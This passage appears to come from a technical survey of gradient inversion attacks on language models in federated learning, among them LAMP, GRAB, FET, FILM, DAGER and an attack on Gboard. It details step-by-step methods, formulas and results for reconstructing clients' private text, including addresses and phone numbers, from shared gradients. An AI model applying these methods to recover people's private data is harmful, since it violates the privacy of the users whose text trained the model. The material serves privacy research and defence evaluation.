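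After every 75 small steps, LAMP tries 200 random rearrangements of the current sentence. Each one does one of four things:

- swaps two tokens
- moves one token to another place
- moves a run of tokens to another place
- moves the beginning of the sentence to the end

LAMP accepts a rearrangement if it lowers the total

L_rec + α_lm · L_lm

L_lm measures how unlikely the sentence is as English. It is the negative log-probability that GPT-2 assigns to each token given the ones before it, averaged over all tokens. The paper calls this perplexity, although that term more often means the exponential of this average. The constant α_lm, set to 0.2 for the cosine version, controls how much fluency counts.

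Suppose, with invented numbers, that "nice weather is" has a reconstruction loss of 0.10 and an L_lm of 7, for a total of 1.5, and that "weather is nice" has a reconstruction loss of 0.11 and an L_lm of 5, for a total of 1.11. LAMP accepts the second order because its total is lower, although its gradient fits slightly worse.

One of the paper's examples shows an error these moves can repair. The private sentence was "i have six too many marbles." After 500 steps, LAMP had "many marbles have six. too." Moving the first two words to the end would nearly restore the original order. LAMP's final result was "have six. too many marbles.", while TAG's was "have six too manys, marble".

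### The single-sentence test

In their main comparison, Balunović and colleagues attacked 100 CoLA sentences, typically of 5 to 9 words, each separately on a pre-trained BERT-base. All the attacks received the true sentence length. TAG's code was not public, so they wrote their own version, which they reported did as well as the original or better. They also ran LAMP with one part removed or changed at a time. All scores are F-scores out of 100.

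| Attack | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLG | 59.3 | 7.7 | 46.2 |
| TAG | 78.9 | 10.2 | 53.3 |
| LAMP (cosine loss) | 89.6 | 51.9 | 76.2 |
| LAMP with Euclidean distance only | 69.4 | 30.1 | 58.8 |
| LAMP without the length penalty | 84.5 | 38.0 | 69.1 |
| LAMP without the language model | 86.7 | 26.6 | 66.9 |
| LAMP without rearrangements | 86.6 | 29.6 | 67.4 |
| LAMP with rearrangements only at the end | 87.4 | 28.6 | 66.9 |

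LAMP's lead over TAG is much larger than the variation between runs. LAMP's ROUGE-2 averaged 50.0 over ten random starts, with a standard deviation of 2.4. Over ten different sets of 100 sentences, it averaged 48.4, with a standard deviation of 5.5, compared with an average of 10.7 for TAG. Differences of two or three points in the table could be due to chance.

The language model accounts for only about half of the improvement in ROUGE-2. Without rearrangements, and so without GPT-2, LAMP scores 29.6, nearly three times TAG's score. That part of the gain must come from the loss, the penalty and a more careful initialization, in which LAMP draws 500 random inputs, keeps the best, and tries 500 reorderings of it.

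The test also overturned the TAG paper's suggestion that small models were more resilient, which Deng and colleagues had based on their finding that larger models leaked more. On TinyBERT, a compressed BERT with six layers, LAMP reached a ROUGE-1 of 93.9, higher than its score on BERT-base, so TAG's score of only 43.9 reflected the weakness of the attack rather than the safety of the model.

### Why the right words come back in the wrong order

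DLG and TAG recover many of the words but few of the neighbouring word pairs. One cause is that attention compares vectors without regard to their position in the sentence, so word order affects BERT's computation only through the position vector added to each token's embedding. If all the position vectors were zero and the client did not train them, every ordering of a sentence's words would produce the same gradient. Real position vectors are not zero, but the token embeddings outweigh them, so two orderings of the same words can match the observed gradient almost equally well.

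The other cause is that the search moves in small steps. To exchange two words, it would have to change both rows gradually, and halfway through, neither row would resemble a real token. The mismatch can rise during the exchange, and the search then reverses. Rearrangements avoid this by switching directly to the new order.

LAMP's ablation tests suggest that rearranging words is not enough on its own. When rearrangements were scored by reconstruction loss alone, ROUGE-2 was 26.6, no better than without rearrangements. Adding GPT-2 to the scoring raised ROUGE-2 to 51.9, while ROUGE-1 rose only from 86.7 to 89.6. GPT-2 mainly helped order words already recovered from the gradient. It could not add new words, because the moves only rearrange existing ones.

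LAMP therefore partly guesses word order from what is normal in English. This works well for "weather is nice", but it helps less when several orders are equally fluent. If a medical note mentions ten milligrams of one drug and two of another, swapping the numbers gives an equally plausible sentence, and LAMP can tell which dose belongs to which drug only from the gradient.

### GRAB

A later attack suggests that the gradient contains more information about word order than LAMP's random moves could find. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents GRAB, which orders the words without a language model. Like LAMP, GRAB alternates between small steps on the embeddings and a search over word orders, but it uses a beam search. At each position in the sentence, it tries every recovered token, computes the gradient mismatch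 for each, and keeps the four best versions before moving to the next position. Unlike rearrangement alone, this search can also remove a duplicated word or repeat one that should appear twice.

GRAB also deals with dropout, a common training technique that earlier attacks assumed was off. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step to prevent overfitting. The client's gradient depends on which units were off. The attacker does not know which ones were, so even the correct text would produce a gradient different from the client's.

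GRAB treats the missing information as one more unknown. It starts with a random mask, a list of numbers stating how far each unit is on, and adjusts the mask together with the embeddings and the label:

minimise D(g′(E, y, Ψ), g) over E, y and Ψ

Here E is the matrix of embeddings, y the label and Ψ the mask, whose values must stay between 0 and 1. D is TAG's combined distance. The attacker needs to know the dropout rate and where the model applies dropout, but both are part of the model's design.

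Feng and colleagues tested the attacks on 64 CoLA sentences with dropout on and the embedding tables frozen, so the client does not train them or send their gradients. The scores below are averages over three runs on BERT-base, with one sentence attacked at a time.

| Attack | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMP (cosine loss) | 75.9 | 36.4 | 60.1 |
| GRAB without the mask | 76.9 | 49.5 | 67.3 |
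| GRAB | 87.7 | 64.3 | 78.2 |
| GRAB without knowing the label | 88.6 | 65.7 | 78.8 |

Without estimating the dropout mask, GRAB uses the gradient alone to find about as many words as LAMP, but puts many more of them in the right order. Estimating the mask improves both word recovery and ordering. Dropout lowers the full attack's scores very little: with dropout off and trainable embeddings, they were 86.4, 67.6 and 78.3.

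GRAB takes 10,000 steps on the embeddings, compared with LAMP's 2,000. The extra steps probably do not explain the gap, because when Feng and colleagues gave the older attacks 10,000 steps, the attacks stopped improving near their usual stopping points.

LAMP's lower scores in this test are harder to interpret. Balunović and colleagues state that they assume frozen embeddings, but Feng and colleagues class LAMP's original setting as one with trainable embeddings. The gradients of trainable embeddings may help the search even if the attacker never reads tokens from them directly. If Feng and colleagues are right, LAMP's drop in ROUGE-1 from 89.6 to 75.9 combines the effects of dropout, frozen embeddings and a different sample of sentences. Anyone comparing these attacks should check which layers' gradients were included in the distance.

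### Searching over tokens directly

The methods so far all round embeddings to tokens, an error-prone step. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2025) avoid this step in *Gradient Inversion Attack in Federated Learning* with FET, an attack whose candidates are all sequences of real tokens.

FET first uses the gradient of the embedding layer to work out how many tokens the text has and which different tokens occur in it. For a text of ten different tokens, this leaves about 3.6 million possible orders to search, rather than some 10⁴⁴ ten-token sequences from the whole vocabulary. FET then looks for the sequence whose gradient matches the client's, using a broad search to find promising candidates and a local search to refine them. Gao and colleagues found that the gradient of the fully connected layer was enough to guide this search.

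Working with real tokens also lets the attacker tell when the search has succeeded. If the text and label are right and dropout is off, the two gradients agree down to rounding error. A search over embeddings rarely gets that close.

Gao and colleagues report that FET raised exact match rates across three datasets by an average of 39% on TinyBERT, 20% on BERT-base and 15% on BERT-large. They too conclude that using a smaller model does not protect the text. These increases are hard to interpret without the starting rates. A 20% increase from a rate of 10% could mean 12% or 30%, depending on whether it is relative or in percentage points. The figures also cannot be compared with GRAB's ROUGE scores.

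FET's first step requires the gradient for the embedding layer. A client that freezes this layer, as in GRAB's test, doesn't send that gradient, so FET would have to get its list of tokens another way.

### What the attacker needs

All of these attacks require knowing or guessing how many rows the matrix has. Balunović and colleagues argue that an attacker who does not know the text's length can run the attack once for each possible length. This is feasible for one short sentence, but the number of possible combinations of lengths grows quickly with the number of texts. GRAB needs only the length of the longest text in a batch, because its beam search can place padding tokens at the end of the shorter ones. FET obtains the length from the gradient.

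Not knowing the label is less of an obstacle. DLG, TAG and GRAB can all adjust a made-up label along with the text, and doing so did not lower GRAB's scores. LAMP assumes the attacker knows the label.

LAMP's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. For each sentence, it takes up to 2,000 steps on the embeddings and checks more than 5,000 rearrangements, computing a new gradient each time. A test of 100 sentences on BERT-base took 8 to 16 hours on one graphics card, or roughly 5 to 10 minutes per sentence. On BERT-large, LAMP needed about half an hour per sentence. A server could easily do this for one chosen client, but not for thousands of phones in every round. Kalikman and colleagues describe this kind of matching as computationally heavy and unstable for modern models, and *SOMP* (2026) describes both LAMP and GRAB as limited when texts are long or the gradient combines many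 of them.

In *Learning To Invert*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) train a second network to predict a text from its gradient, instead of running a separate search for each text. They train it on other texts, whose gradients they can compute. The trained network needs only one pass per gradient, but the attacker must have a collection of texts similar to the private ones. The training gradients also come from one set of weights, so the attacker would probably have to retrain the network as the shared model changes. BERT's gradient is so large that Wu and colleagues first compress it by assigning its entries at random to a smaller number of bins and summing each bin.

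How well gradient matching works also depends heavily on its settings. With its default settings, LAMP scored a ROUGE-1 of only 17.3 on BERT-large in GRAB's test with dropout. With more steps, a different optimiser, a new step-size schedule and a limit on the size of each update, it scored 76.4 on the same model. A low score from this family of attacks is therefore weak evidence of privacy unless the evaluator has tuned the attack for the model being tested.

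## Recovering the words first and the order second

Gradient matching searches for the words and their order together. In another family of attacks, the attacker first reads the bag of tokens directly from the gradient of the embedding table, which takes almost no computation, and then only has to arrange the tokens into sentences. FET also begins this way, but the attacks below build sentences one token at a time, guided by a language model's predictions.

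### How the embedding gradient reveals the tokens

Every token in the vocabulary has its own row in the embedding table, and the model uses a row only when that token occurs in the text. The gradient of the row for token v is therefore

∂L/∂W_v = Σ ∂L/∂e_i, over all positions i that hold v

where e_i is the embedding at position i. If v doesn't occur, there is nothing to add up and the row is zero. A client that trains on "the patient was given morphine" sends a table with five filled rows (if each word is one token) and some 30,000 rows of zeros. Adding more texts to the batch makes the bag larger but does not hide any token in it, because tokens never share a row.

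Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) described this leak in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* and tested what an attacker could learn from the bag alone. To find out whether another participant trained on a particular review, an attacker with a copy of it checks whether all its words are in the bag of some batch. On Yelp reviews of doctors, this test found every review that was in a batch. But the share of positive results that were correct fell from 92% with batches of 32 reviews to 62% with batches of 512, because a large bag also contains all the words of many reviews that were not in the batch. Zhu and colleagues call this kind of leakage "shallow" because the words have no order. Melis and colleagues could still use the same kind of bag to tell, almost perfectly, which type of medical specialist a batch of reviews was about.

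### When input and output share a table

A model that predicts the next token also needs an output table, with one row for each token it might predict. Pythia keeps the input and output tables separate. GPT-2, Gemma and the smallest Llama 3.2 model use one table for both purposes, which is known as tying. The model gives every token in the vocabulary some probability at every position, so no row of a tied table has a zero gradient. Shrikanth and colleagues point out that tying is standard in small models, the ones most likely to train on phones.

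Tying matters only if the client's task is to predict tokens. A BERT model trained to sort reviews into two classes doesn't use an output table over the vocabulary, so the rows for unused tokens in the embedding gradient remain zero.

With a tied table, the attacker has to separate the tokens by the size of their rows. Fowl and colleagues take the logarithm of each row's length and keep the rows whose logarithm is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average. For GPT-2 and 13,824 tokens of text, this method identified the distinct tokens with 97.1% accuracy.

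Shrikanth and colleagues start from the 4,096 largest rows instead, preferring false tokens to missing ones. On GPT-2 they captured 875 of 906 tokens, but only 21% of the tokens in their bag were real. That is almost exactly 875 out of 4,096, so the later step meant to drop unused tokens removed hardly any. On Pythia, whose input and output tables are separate, they found 866 of 921 tokens and no false ones. The 55 missing tokens are probably those that occurred only at the end of a text, where the model predicts them but never receives them as input. Such tokens leave a trace in the output table, where the attack searches for them.

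### How often each token occurs

Some models add a bias to each token's output score, and its gradient reveals how often the token occurred. If p_t(v) is the probability that the model gave token v at position t, then

∂L/∂b_v = Σ_t p_t(v) − (number of times v was the correct next token)

The probabilities are usually small, so the gradient is close to minus the count. Suppose the text is "the patient took the morphine" and the model has to predict all five words. With invented numbers, the bias gradient might be −1.8 for "the" and −0.9 for each of the other three words. The attacker, who must know the total number of tokens, divides the sum of −4.5 by five and estimates that each occurrence contributes about −0.9. The attacker then counts each word once and subtracts its contribution. Only "the" has anything left, so the remaining word must be a second "the".

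Fowl and colleagues estimated word frequencies with over 99% accuracy by this method. GPT-2 has no output bias, so they used the lengths of the embedding rows instead, which grow less regularly with a word's count. They reached 93.1% token accuracy for GPT-2 this way. In BERT's original training task, only the masked words have a negative bias gradient, so the attacker has to use the embedding rows there too.

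### From a bag to an order

For a single text, the gradient can also reveal the order. BERT and GPT-2 add a position vector to each token's embedding, and two vectors that the model adds together receive the same gradient. If "morphine" occurs once, in eighth place, the gradient of its row equals the gradient of the row for position 8, and the attacker can match the two. Tying breaks this equality because it adds the output gradient to the token's row. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier attack, APRIL, that recovers a whole sequence from the gradients of the position table when the batch holds one text. In a larger batch, the row for position 8 contains the sum over every text's eighth token, so this matching fails and the attacker needs another way to find the order.

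### FILM

*Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models* (Gupta, Gao and colleagues, 2022) uses the shared model itself as that guide. Its attack, FILM, targets GPT-2 while it trains to predict the next token. An eavesdropper reads one client's gradient, extracts the bag and builds a sentence by beam search, starting from tokens that begin with a capital letter. At each step, the model estimates how likely each token in the bag is to come next, and the attack keeps the most probable sentence beginnings, typically 32, until they reach 40 words.

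FILM's bag of words doesn't record how often each word occurs, and language models tend to produce repetitive text, so the search penalises repeated word pairs. In the paper's tests, this penalty worked about as well as using the true counts.

Beam search can produce the right words in the wrong roles. The paper's example is a search that returns "The mouse chases the cat." when the private sentence is "The cat chases the mouse." FILM therefore tries up to 200 rounds of moving phrases and another 200 of swapping, deleting or inserting single tokens. It keeps the version x with the lowest score:

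S(x) = perplexity(x) + β · ‖∇L(x)‖

The second term is the size of the gradient that the candidate sentence produces, which is small if the model fits the sentence well. FILM never compares this gradient with the client's. It uses the client's gradient only to get the list of tokens and the length of the longest text, and everything else comes from the model.

The table shows FILM's scores on Wikipedia sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack recovered one sentence from each of 20 batches, and the last column gives the best of the 20.

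| Batch size | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Best ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 128 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

The paper describes recovery at batch size 1 as near-perfect, which is accurate for the best case but not the average. Its main result, recovery from batches of up to 128 sentences, means recovering parts of one sentence per batch. The scores hardly change between batch sizes of 16 and 128, perhaps because a fluent sentence is more likely to resemble one of 128 originals than one of 16.

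On emails from the energy company Enron, the average ROUGE-L at batch size 128 was also 0.29, but the best was 0.72. Two of the best recoveries, from batches of 16 and 128, describe the dismissal of the company's finance chief. The resulting loss is $35 million in one and more than $1 billion in the other. Both are in good English, and the attacker cannot tell which figure to believe.

The choice of test sentences also favoured the attack. Gupta and colleagues kept only sentences of fewer than 40 tokens with a perplexity below 50 under the pre-trained GPT-2. GPT-2 predicts such sentences fairly well, and FILM depends on its predictions. Even so, when attacking one Wikipedia sentence at a time, FILM recovered on average only 28% of the names of people, places and organisations without an error.

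### How much FILM depends on memorisation

In these tests, the model had usually trained on the private sentences already. A language model gives higher probabilities to text it has trained on several times, which helps the beam search find that text. To measure the effect, Gupta and colleagues attacked single sentences at different stages of training. The average ROUGE-L was 0.41 before the model had trained on any of the text and 0.53 afterwards. The full run had 90,000 steps of 16 sentences on a set of 200,000, so the model trained on each sentence about seven times.

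The examples suggest that memorisation matters more than its moderate effect on these scores would imply. In one private sentence, the short-tail stingray forages for food both at night and during the day. Before training, FILM returned a jumble that included "short-tail stingray at night during night day during day". After 20,000 steps it recovered most of the sentence, and after 40,000 steps all of it. By the ROUGE-L formula, the whole jumble already scores 0.52, because eight of its 17 words happen to be in the right order. FILM could therefore average 0.41 on a model that hasn't seen the text while recovering very few readable sentences.

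When GPT-2 started from random weights, the attack was weaker throughout, and after 80,000 steps it still had not recovered the stingray sentence. The results from before training are more relevant to a deployment where each text is used only once.

To recover more of a batch, FILM can repeat the search while penalising word sequences it has already produced. With 100 repetitions on batches of 16, it recovered 34% of the originals with a ROUGE-L above 0.25. This threshold is low enough that the stingray jumble would easily pass it. Only 7% of the 100 outputs passed, and the attacker would still have to identify them.

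The attack fails if the attacker can't recover the bag of words. Gupta and colleagues describe reading it from the non-zero rows of the embedding table's gradient, although their equations use one table for input and output. Sharing a table leaves no row at zero, so anyone repeating the attack on GPT-2 also needs a cutoff on row size. Setting the smallest gradient entries to zero gives little protection, since 90% of the tokens remained identifiable after the client had removed 99.99% of the entries. The defence the paper proposes is to freeze the embedding table. This barely affected a pre-trained GPT-2, whose perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 11.40 to 11.48, but the perplexity of a model trained from scratch rose from 27 to 119. Freezing the table also may not be enough if the client trains small added layers called adapters, since *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated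 Large Language Models* (2026) infers the bag from the adapters' gradients.

### The attack on Google's keyboard model

Unlike FILM, which depends on what the model memorized in earlier rounds, Suliman and Leith's attack uses what the model has learned in the current round. They extracted the next-word model from the Gboard app and used text messages as the private data. The model is a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a summary of the words so far.

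They find the words from the sign of the output bias gradient. By the formula above, it is normally negative for the words the user typed and positive for all others. When they trained the model for one step on "learning online is not so private", the biases of those six words moved in the opposite direction to all the others. Each of the six moved by about 0.001, the learning rate, so each of their gradients was very close to −1.

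Anyone reimplementing the published algorithm should check its sign. It subtracts the old weights from the new ones and looks for negative values, but training subtracts the gradient, so the typed words should have positive values in that difference.

To restore the order, Suliman and Leith put questions to the client's updated model:

1. Give it the start-of-sentence marker and one word from the bag.
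2. Take the most probable next word, considering only words in the bag, and repeat until the sentence is complete.
3. Do the same for every other word in the bag.
4. Rank the resulting sentences by how much the update lowered their perplexity, and keep as many as the client had.

The ranking score is (PP_old − PP_new) / PP_old, where PP is the negative log-probability summed over the sentence. If an update lowers PP from 20 to 12 for one sentence and from 15 to 14 for another, their scores are 40% and 7%. The first sentence is therefore more likely to be private text, even though it was less probable under the old model. FILM's score, by contrast, favours the sentences that are most probable under the model.

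Suliman and Leith tested clients with 16 to 256 sentences of four words each. Word F1 was high at every batch size and amount of local training. Word order, which they scored by edit distance, improved as the client trained for 50, 100 and then 1,000 passes, because the updated model came closer to reproducing the messages. Long local training therefore helps this attack, although it makes gradient matching harder.

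After a single FedSGD step, the model has learned much less. The attacker can compensate by exaggerating the update, replacing the new weights θ_1 with θ_1 + s(θ_1 − θ_0). This has the same effect as a learning rate 1 + s times as large, and sometimes produced good sentences. However, four words have only 24 possible orders, so these results are weak evidence about longer text.

### Checking whole sentences against the gradient

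Neither of these attacks can confirm that a sentence it returns was really in the data. Shrikanth and colleagues add such a check, and once they have confirmed a sentence, they can remove its contribution from the gradient. Their attacker is a client who has subtracted its own share from the broadcast update and holds R, the average gradient of the other clients. The attack then repeats four steps:

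1. Read the bag of tokens from R.
2. Propose sentences by beam search.
3. Verify each proposal against R.
4. Subtract the gradients of the verified sentences, and start again with what is left.

It stops when a pass verifies nothing new.

**Proposing sentences.** The search uses the gradient of the output table, which records what came before each token. For the row of token v, which has the gradient o_v,

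−o_v = Σ h(x), over the beginnings x that v followed, − Σ p(v|x) · h(x), over all beginnings x

Here h(x) is the vector the model computes after reading the beginning x, and each term has a positive weight from the averaging. If a client's text contains "the patient was given ten milligrams", the row for "milligrams" includes the vector for "the patient was given ten". An attacker who has guessed these five words can compute the same vector, because in a decoder it doesn't depend on later words. The attacker can then test whether it points in the same direction as −o_v.

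The score for adding v to a beginning x is

cosine(h(x), −o_v) + λ · log p(v|x)

The second term measures ordinary fluency, and λ is only 0.02 to 0.05. Before taking the cosine, the attack rescales the vectors and removes the directions that all rows share. This reduces the background, which is the second sum in the formula for −o_v. The attack starts a separate search from every token in the bag and keeps the four best partial sequences at each step.

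**Verifying them.** For each distinct token in a proposed sentence except the last, the attacker computes the gradient g that the sentence would give to the token's embedding row. If the sentence was in the data, and the token occurred nowhere else, the observed row r must be a multiple of g. The best-fitting multiple is

β = (g · r) / ‖g‖²

The same β must also fit a second pair of gradients, taken at the output of the model's first block. Shrikanth and colleagues accept a sentence if at least three tokens pass both tests, their values of β are nearly equal, and one of these tokens is close to the end of the sentence. The last condition rules out sentences that are correct but incomplete.

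Suppose the β values for "patient", "given" and "milligrams" are 0.0078, 0.0078 and 0.0079. The sentence evidently entered the average with a weight of about 1/128. If the proposed sentence had "two" where the original has "ten", the gradients of the other words would change too, and their rows would no longer fit.

The second pair of gradients is available because Pythia and GPT-J run each block's attention and feed-forward layers in parallel. The first block's feed-forward layers therefore receive each token's embedding unmixed, whereas in most transformers they receive the output of the attention layer, which mixes tokens. The attacker can compute the feed-forward activations for every token in the bag and solve a system of linear equations for each token's gradient. The solution is unique only if the number of distinct tokens doesn't exceed the width of the feed-forward layer, which is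 greater than d. Repeated tokens count once, so an aggregate can contain far more than d tokens in total.

**Subtracting them.** Common words such as "the" occur in many texts, so their rows fit no single sentence. A sentence can pass only if enough of its tokens are, in effect, its own. Subtracting a verified sentence removes its part from all the rows it touched, and some of the tokens it shared may then belong to one remaining sentence only. The attacker computes

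R_new = R − Σ β_x · ∇L(x), over all verified sentences x

and always subtracts from the original R. When almost nothing remains of a token's row, the token leaves the bag, which also makes the next search smaller.

### What each part contributes

In the main test, on movie reviews with Pythia-160M, the first pass verified 51 of the 128 texts. Seven more passes found another 49, and all 100 were correct. Shrikanth and colleagues then changed parts of the attack:

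| Version | Exact texts out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 100 |
| First pass only | 51 |
| Search without the gradient term | 0 |
| Search without fluency | 48 |
| Fluency weight λ fixed at 0.1 | 32 |
| Two beginnings kept instead of four | 87 |
| Eight or sixteen kept | 104 |

Without the gradient term, the search relies only on the bag and the model's fluency score, much like FILM's search, and it proposed no text that passed. Giving fluency too much weight did more harm than leaving it out. These reviews were cut off at 16 tokens and were new to the model, so fluency, which reflects what is usually said, was a poor guide to what these clients had written.

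Rescaling the vectors has less consistent effects. Leaving it out raised the result from 100 to 111 on movie reviews, but lowered it from 117 to 29 on medical abstracts and articles from PubMed. Shrikanth and colleagues suggest that the many repeated phrases in the reviews are responsible.

The attack took 11 to 19 minutes on one graphics card for 64 texts of up to 16 tokens. It recovered a street address, phone numbers and a remark about a doctor's appointment word for word from a single update computed on 128 Enron sentences.

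The method depends on the model and the server. GPT-2 and Mistral-7B lack the parallel design, so Shrikanth and colleagues had to use the less precise, reduced version of their attack on them. On Mistral-7B, it recovered 7 of 32 reviews. The full attack recovered nothing when the server used FedAdam, which rescales each entry of the average gradient before applying it. In the first round, this leaves little more than the signs of the entries, so the client can no longer work out R by subtraction. Shrikanth and colleagues caution that an attack designed for FedAdam might still succeed.

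The attack must also recover at least one sentence before it can subtract anything. As an aggregate grows, more of its tokens occur in several texts, and fewer sentences have three tokens that fit. If no sentence passes on the first attempt, there is nothing to subtract and the attack ends.

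## Exact recovery by testing candidate tokens against the gradient

Unlike the attacks in the previous section, DAGER works even if the client freezes the embedding table. It uses the gradients of the first two attention layers to test whether a given vector could have been an input to the corresponding layer. By testing every token in the vocabulary and then progressively longer pieces of text, an attacker can often recover a whole batch exactly, without using a language model to score the text for fluency.

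### The space the inputs span

Let Z be the matrix of inputs to an attention layer, with one row for each token in the batch, and let Q be the layer's queries. By the formula for linear layers, the gradient of the query weights is

∂L/∂W_Q = Zᵀ · ∂L/∂Q

Every column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the input vectors. The attacker doesn't know the weights, but whatever they are, each column lies in the span of the input vectors, which is the set of all their weighted sums.

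Suppose the hidden dimension is 3 and the private text has two tokens, whose inputs are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). They span a plane in which the third number is always the sum of the first two. If the output gradients are (1, 2, −1) and (1, −1, 3), the gradient the client sends has the columns

(1, 1, 2), (2, −1, 1) and (−1, 3, 2)

Neither input is among the three columns, but all three lie in the plane, and any two of them determine it. The attacker can now test candidates by their distance from the plane. The vector (1, 0, 1) lies in the plane, so its distance is 0 and it passes. The vector (1, 1, 0) is 1.15 away from the nearest point in the plane, (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), so the attacker rejects it.

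If the text had a third token whose input lay outside the plane, the three inputs would span the whole three-dimensional space. Every candidate would then have a distance of 0, so the test would not reject any of them.

In real models too, the total number of tokens in the batch, b, must be smaller than the hidden dimension d, not counting padding. The smallest GPT-2 has a d of 768, so 24 texts of 32 tokens each are too many. Llama 2 7B has a d of 4,096 and Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192, so an attacker can test more text at once with a larger model.

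### The two theorems

*DAGER* proves two results about this test. The first is that if b < d and ∂L/∂Q has rank b, the columns of ∂L/∂W_Q span the same space as the rows of Z. A matrix's rank is the number of its linearly independent rows, so the rank condition means that no token's output gradient is a linear combination of the others'.

The argument above proves that the columns lie in the span of the inputs. They also cover that whole span, because the mixing can be undone when the output gradients have full rank. In the example, adding the first two columns gives (3, 0, 3), which is three times the first input. The attacker doesn't know which columns to add, but only needs to know that some combination works.

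The theorem fails without the rank condition. If both tokens had the output gradient (1, 2, −1), every column would be a multiple of (1, 1, 2). The columns would span only a line, and both true inputs would be 0.71 away from it, so the test would reject them.

DAGER argues that the condition holds in practice for any loss that depends on every input token. In next-token prediction, the last token of a text is an exception because it serves only as a target. The attack also scored above 99 on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 with a different loss function or activation function.

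Another exception is the first token in a decoder. It can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 whatever its query is, and its row of ∂L/∂Q is zero. The theorem also holds for the key and value layers, which don't have this exception, so a reimplementation of the test for decoders should include one of them. The exception doesn't matter if every text begins with the same start marker.

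The second theorem is that if b < d, a random vector has zero probability of lying in the span. This is why a candidate that passes is probably genuine. But embeddings are not random vectors, and some wrong candidates do pass. Suppose the model simply adds a position vector to each token's embedding, and a batch has "the" in positions 1 and 5 and "morphine" in position 5. Then

"morphine" at 5 + "the" at 1 − "the" at 5 = "morphine" at 1

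so "morphine" passes as a first word even if no text begins with it.

This probably explains one of the paper's results. For a GPT-2 batch of 32 texts totaling 391 tokens, the first-layer test cut the candidates for the first position from about 50,000 to just under 300, although at most 32 could be correct. Testing the remaining candidates at the second layer left exactly the correct ones.

### Running the test on a computer

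Computers round numbers, so a true input is never at a distance of exactly 0. DAGER first applies a singular value decomposition to the gradient, which gives a set of perpendicular directions and the strength of each. It drops the directions that are too weak to be anything but rounding error. For a candidate z, it then computes

distance = ‖z − (projection of z onto the remaining directions)‖

and accepts z if the distance is below 0.00001 at the first layer or 0.001 at the second.

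When a batch has so many tokens that the gradient spans the whole space, DAGER keeps only the strongest d − 20 directions, which is 748 for the smallest GPT-2. The theorem no longer applies, but the attack can still recover part of the text if the batch is not far over the limit.

### Assembling sentences in a decoder

The first layer's input at each position depends only on the token there and perhaps its position, so the test at that layer cannot show which tokens belong to the same text. The second layer's inputs can. By then, attention has mixed each token with the ones before it and no others, so the vector at position 5 is right only if all of the first five tokens are right. DAGER uses this as follows:

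1. Test every token in the vocabulary at every position against the first layer's gradient. The last position with a surviving token gives the length of the longest text.
2. Run each survivor for position 1 through the first block of the model, and test the result against the second layer's gradient.
3. Extend every surviving beginning by each candidate for the next position, and test the new vector at the second layer.
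4. Repeat step 3 until no beginning can be extended, then return the best B different sequences.

Suppose a batch contains "the patient slept" and "morphine was given". After step 1, the attacker has two candidates for each position, which make eight possible sentences. "The patient" passes the second-layer test and "the was" fails, so the attacker can skip every sentence that begins with "the was".

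With 32 texts of 12 tokens and 32 candidates at each position, there are about 10¹⁸ possible sentences. Building the sentences one token at a time, by testing each of the 32 candidates after each of 32 partial sentences, takes only about 12,000 tests across the 12 positions.

Models such as Llama encode position inside the attention layers, so step 1 gives one list of tokens for the whole batch rather than one per position. The attacker must then try the full list at every position in step 3, which takes longer but still recovers the order.

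### Enumeration in an encoder

In an encoder, every second-layer vector depends on the whole sentence, so the attacker can test only complete sentences. With one text in the batch, the first-layer test normally leaves one token per position, so there is nothing to search. With B texts of n tokens each, there are roughly B^n combinations. Four texts of ten tokens give about a million, and eight give about a billion.

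DAGER uses several shortcuts to limit the search:

- It finds where each text ends by testing for the end-of-text token at every position.
- It keeps only the B closest tokens at each position.
- It recovers shorter texts first and removes their tokens from the lists before it searches for longer ones.
- If more than ten million combinations remain, it tests a random ten million and returns the closest.

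For eight texts of ten tokens, ten million combinations are less than 1% of the total, so the attack will usually miss the exact sentences unless the other shortcuts have already shortened the lists. Removing tokens can also cause errors. If a short text and a longer one share a word at the same position, the published algorithm deletes that word before it reaches the longer text.

For decoders, the paper gives the cost as proportional to

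P²·B·V·d² + d³ + P³·B³·d²

where P is the length of the longest text and V the size of the vocabulary. The terms cover the first-layer tests, the decomposition and the assembly of sentences. For encoders, the last term becomes B^P·P²·d². With texts of ten tokens, doubling the batch therefore multiplies the cost of assembly by 8 in a decoder and by about 1,000 in an encoder.

### Single-text results and running times

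*DAGER* compares the attack with LAMP on 100 single texts from each of three two-class datasets. The texts are typically 4 to 13 words long in SST-2 and 10 to 27 in Rotten Tomatoes, and those in CoLA are shorter. The table gives running times in minutes per text, calculated from the paper's totals.

| Model and dataset | LAMP: ROUGE-1 / ROUGE-2 | DAGER: ROUGE-1 / ROUGE-2 | LAMP: minutes | DAGER: minutes |
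|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, CoLA | 73.3 / 43.3 | 100 / 100 | 9.5 | 0.9 |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 62.2 / 31.8 | 100 / 86.0 | 9.8 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, Rotten Tomatoes | 31.4 / 9.3 | 100 / 100 | 9.7 | 1.1 |
| BERT, CoLA | 89.6 / 51.9 | 100 / 100 | 6.6 | under 0.1 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 88.8 / 56.8 | 100 / 100 | 10.3 | under 0.1 |
| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 64.7 / 16.5 | 100 / 100 | 10.4 | under 0.1 |

The one score below 100 is due to the scoring software, not a failure of the attack. Some SST-2 texts have only one word and therefore no word pairs, and the software gave them a ROUGE-2 of 0. BERT's score on the same dataset doesn't show this effect, perhaps because its tokenizer puts a marker at each end of a text.

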